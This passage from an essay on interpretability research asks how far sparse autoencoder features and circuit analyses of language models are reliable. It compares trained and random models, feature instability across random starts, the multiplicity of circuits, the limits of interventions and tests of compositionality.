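A language model described each of 100 features from each autoencoder. It then read texts with some words marked and used the description to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1.

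Features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones, and only the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was visible in the smallest models and narrowed in the larger ones, which had up to 6.9 billion weights.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve structure that is already in the text. The toy model from the last section, with football at (1, 0), rivers at (−0.5, 0.87) and music at (−0.5, −0.87), shows how. Suppose the next layer has arbitrary weights, with its first unit computing x + 2y and its second 0.5x − y. Football moves to (1, 0.5), rivers to (1.24, −1.12) and music to (−2.24, 0.62). The layer has learned nothing, but the three topics still have separate directions, which an autoencoder can find and a language model can describe.

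One difference was that features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, while features in the random models tended to respond to one word or a few. For example, one feature of an untrained model was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or sports shoes. The description scores did not reflect this difference.

The old objection therefore still applies to any claim that rests on good descriptions alone. It has less force against a claim that comes with an untrained control, and a newer measure separates trained from untrained networks better than description scores do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained many autoencoders on the same model from different random starts and counted how many features reappeared. Many did on a trained GPT-2, but the share that reliably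 reappeared collapsed on a GPT-2 with random weights, even though the descriptions could still score well.

### Does the result depend on the method or the random start?

Some early results depended on the method of analysis, including the automata that Kolen criticised and the bands in the logic network. Others depended on the random starting weights, which determined what each of NETtalk's hidden units did. Sparse autoencoders make the problem sharper, because an analyst can now study the same trained network twice and get different features.

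Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one with a feature in the other, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine between the two was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. They found that 42% of features were shared between autoencoders with about 32,000 features trained on a small Pythia model, and 30% between autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on the small model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features had good descriptions, so a single autoencoder probably misses a number of interpretable features.

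Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features fail to reappear from run to run. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. The unstable features were active less often (on 0.18% of words on average, against 0.44% for the stable ones) and more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Switching them off did little damage to the rebuilt activations or the model's predictions, even when the team switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

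Gerasimov and colleagues explain the unstable features by arguing that an autoencoder can describe the same region of activation space in several ways. For example, two features that point north and east cover the same flat plane as two that point north-east and north-west, and which pair an autoencoder finds may depend on its starting weights. They built artificial data with 80 independent features and another 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 returned in nearly every run, while the 20 returned in about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature has this cause. Fodor and McLaughlin had raised the same difficulty about Smolensky's sums, that they can be broken into parts in more than one way.

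Analysts can reduce the dependence on the random start. The older type of autoencoder, which uses a sparsity penalty, had almost no unstable features, but it explained less of the variance than a type that keeps only the 64 strongest features. The older type explained 83% with 62 features active at a time, while the other explained 89% but had 10% unstable features. An autoencoder built from the features that recurred across runs, then trained briefly, explained nearly as much variance as a standard one. The objection is therefore weaker for common features that survive retraining. It still applies when an analyst presents the features from a single run as the list of what the model represents.

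The same question arises for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to reproduce one behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked every candidate circuit in a small network that had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or". They found 85 circuits that got every answer right. Each had an average of 536 consistent readings of its units as logic gates such as "and" and "or", for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The median number of explanations was 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer and 910,000 in networks with five. The number fell when a network had to learn several gates at once, so networks trained on more tasks may have fewer possible explanations.

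Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar in five Pythia models. The models had to copy a sequence, predicting D after "A B C D ... A B C". The researchers drew the items from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture, and ran an automatic search for the circuit three times for each condition and model. The 75 resulting circuits differed, and those for rare items were larger. But connections found only in one band's circuits also helped with the other bands. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers concluded that the search finds one of many circuits that do the same job.

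*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) suggests the opposite. It compared circuits from analyses that differed in choices such as the measure of success, the method of switching off components, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. For circuits of the same size, the instability score was 0.27, against 0.42 for random circuits. However, agreement in what the circuits did was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

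The two results may be compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept their method fixed and changed the inputs, whereas *Explanation Multiplicity* changed the method. An analyst who changes the measure of success may be looking for a different circuit. Some of the variation also comes from the model. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), the importance of a component in GPT-2 varies between inputs even when the analyst calculates its effect exactly. The old objection still applies to circuits, and a single circuit needs support from repeated searches before anyone calls it the mechanism.

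### Does the network use what the analyst found?

Most of the early analysts inferred from plots that a network used a cluster or component of its hidden-unit activity. Language-model researchers have largely answered the objection that plots cannot show use, because they now routinely change the activity and look at the output. An intervention can show that the output depends on particular activity, for the inputs and replacement values that the researcher tried. It is less good at showing which procedure the activity belongs to.

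Two different descriptions of a network can both correctly predict what happens when hidden-unit activity is swapped between inputs. In the "exclusive or" network of the first section, H1 fits the label "or" and H2 fits "and", and swapping either unit's activity changes the output as these labels predict. But the pair (H1, H2) has only three values, roughly (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), for no, one and two true statements. Another analyst could therefore say that the network counts true statements and outputs 1 if the count is one. Swapping the whole pair always gives the output that this description predicts.

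Counting and the "or" and "and" labels might be the same account at two levels of detail. To exclude this possibility in their own study, Méloux and colleagues compared only explanations with the same purpose and the same degree of simplification. They took two algorithms for "exclusive or" and searched their small network for units that could hold each algorithm's intermediate steps. They required every swap of activity to change the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, with 159 valid mappings from steps to units in total. Most present-day studies test only one hypothesis about a mechanism, and a successful test does not rule out untested alternatives.

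An intervention can also make a network do something it never does on its own. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2023 warning by Makelov and others that swapping activity may open a "dormant" pathway. Suppose that unit u is 1 for texts about Texas and 0 for texts about California, but has no connection to the output. Unit v is always 0 but has a weight of 5 to the output. An analyst decides that the sum u + v encodes the state, and changes it from 1 to 0 while keeping the difference u − v the same. This moves the units from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), so the output unit's net input falls by 2.5. The analyst has changed the output through v, although v plays no part in how the network normally tells the states apart. The criticised method's developers replied that its explanations still help to predict and control behaviour, which is true but doesn't show that they describe how the network normally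 works.

Removing a component that the network normally uses can also produce the opposite error, making it look unimportant because other components compensate for its loss.

How the researcher tests a circuit also matters. The usual test switches off everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour remains. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each chosen component, including those the search rejected. In their experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

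Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much a successful edit depends on having learned the right features. In their editing test, they copied some feature values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". The model should then say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of everything else. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some weights had to stay at or near random values, on activity from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model:

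| Autoencoder | What stays random | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Near-random directions | Each feature's direction stays at a cosine of at least 0.8 to its random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Fixed directions | Each feature's direction | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Fixed encoder | The weights that decide when each feature is active | 0.60 | 0.63 |

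The variance figures are for one design of autoencoder and the editing scores for another. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match trained autoencoders. The second row fits this conclusion, but its directions are less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start, so these autoencoders had plenty of room to learn. The autoencoders in the last two rows did clearly worse than fully trained ones, but completely random directions still reached an editing score of about 0.6, probably because the test involves learning which of some 74,000 features to copy. Editing scores therefore need a random baseline for comparison, much as Bullinaria's separating directions needed random labels.

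### Do the parts combine as symbols do?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main objection was about how representations combine. The swaps of states and rules in the last section weaken this objection but do not answer it, because each replacement stayed in the same role.

To see what evidence would count, suppose that a model has read "John loves Mary" and an analyst has found the activity that seems to represent John as the lover. Three tests would be informative:

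1. The analyst replaces this activity with the activity for Ann from "Ann fears Bob". If the parts are separable, the model should answer "Ann" when asked who loves Mary, and should still answer "Mary" when asked who is loved.
2. The replacement comes from a sentence where Ann has the other role, such as "Bob fears Ann". A classical symbol for Ann is the same in both roles, so the swap should work once the activity has the right role marker. In Hinton's family-tree network it would fail, because that network learned separate patterns for a person in the question and in the answer.
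3. The replacement is a name that never had the first role in training. This is Hadley's old demand, moved inside the network.

If a model answered ordinary questions correctly but failed the second and third tests, this would count against shared symbols. Passing all three tests would show that its representations are compositional, but not that they are classical, because Smolensky's tensor product code could also pass. In the four-unit version, the analyst would subtract the pattern for John as lover and add the pattern for Ann as lover.

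An analyst could try to tell a tensor product code from classical symbols by overloading the model. In the four-unit code, the vectors for the roles of lover and loved are at right angles, so they do not interfere. Each role vector has only two numbers, so a third would have to overlap with at least one of them. If a language model adds patterns in this way, its errors should increase with the number of items it has to keep track of, and should follow the overlap between their patterns. Separate symbols give no reason to expect errors to follow the overlap. A classicist could still blame the errors on imperfect hardware, so the result would be convincing only if the errors closely matched the overlap.

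The findings of Méloux and colleagues apply here too. An analyst who tests only a symbolic algorithm and finds that it passes has not ruled out an algorithm without symbols. It would be better to write down both algorithms in advance and look for an intervention on which they predict different answers. Existing editing tests don't do this. The Paris test checks whether a model's information about a city's country is separable from its information about the city's language, but the two could also be separable in a long list of unstructured features.

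### Does the description hold outside its data?

The logic network's rule for modus ponens lacked a condition that was not needed for any of its 576 arguments. A description of a language model could omit a necessary condition in the same way, because it is always based on a sample of texts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a test of this kind by taking the circuits they had found with one frequency band and using them on the others. The circuits transferred well. Depending on the model, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for the circuit's own band, so it could have missed smaller ones. To check that the test can detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task where one cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "ignore the prompt and answer from memory". In six of these models, removing components directly had shown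 that the two rules relied on different parts, and the test detected the difference. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement also found that circuits transferred.

This is good evidence, but changing the frequency of the items is a mild test, because the correct procedure for copying is the same for rare and common items. The missing condition in the logic network's rule, by contrast, would matter only for a new kind of argument. Changing the wording is a harder test. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different phrasings of the same input can lead to substantially different circuits, and that this is widespread. A new search method reduced the variation that comes from drawing a new sample of prompts.

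The best-known circuit in a language model has the same weakness. It explains how GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that the circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs.

Such failures may mean that the description is wrong, or that it is right for one template and the model handles other templates differently. Some researchers therefore propose a separate circuit for each template. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* instead treats the dependence on wording as a flaw in current models and in how researchers define a task. On either view, results from one set of prompts are not enough to establish "the circuit for this task", so the objection still applies. The most useful tests use inputs on which two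 candidate rules give different answers, because a sample on which the rules agree, however large, cannot reveal a missing condition.

### How much is left unexplained?

Early analysts could plot a hidden unit's response to all 576 arguments or all 8,124 mushrooms. This made it easier to see what their analysis left out, such as the logic network's two uninterpreted hidden units.

For sparse autoencoders, the usual measure is the explained variance:

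explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)

The error is the difference between an activation vector and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The share of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always giving the average vector. Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders reached 0.89 with 64 active features and 0.90 with 80, and the best in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison reached 0.85. These autoencoders therefore leave 10 to 15% of the variance unexplained. The missing part may matter more than its size suggests. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model, which also misses some of the original model's activity, often predicted a different next word than the original did.

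A high explained variance also doesn't show that the features are the right ones. Nobody can check this on a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each data point was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, numbers that an analyst of a real model wouldn't know.

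In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. The most common appeared in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four types of autoencoder all explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the features that the autoencoders recovered were among the most common. This is partly because of the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, in which the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. An autoencoder can greatly lower its error by learning those features without learning the rest.

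In the simpler version, every feature was equally common, so an autoencoder could not gain by neglecting rare ones. Three of the autoencoders still explained about 67% of the variance, and one of these matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features with a cosine above 0.8. Most of its features were therefore poor matches for any true feature, yet together they rebuilt the data fairly well. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each data point, recovered 99.9% of the true features. It did best in both versions, but Gerasimov and colleagues found it among the most dependent on its random start, so recovering the true features and giving consistent results across random starts do not guarantee each other.

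The artificial data consists of sparse sums of fixed directions, as sparse autoencoders assume, and its features occur independently. These conditions favor the method, so a failure is hard to excuse. Success is weaker evidence about language models, where features are correlated and may not all be directions. The last objection therefore still applies, and it is stronger than in the 1990s. Dawson and his colleagues could look for a procedure they had trained into their mushroom network, but no one has a list of what a large language model has learned.
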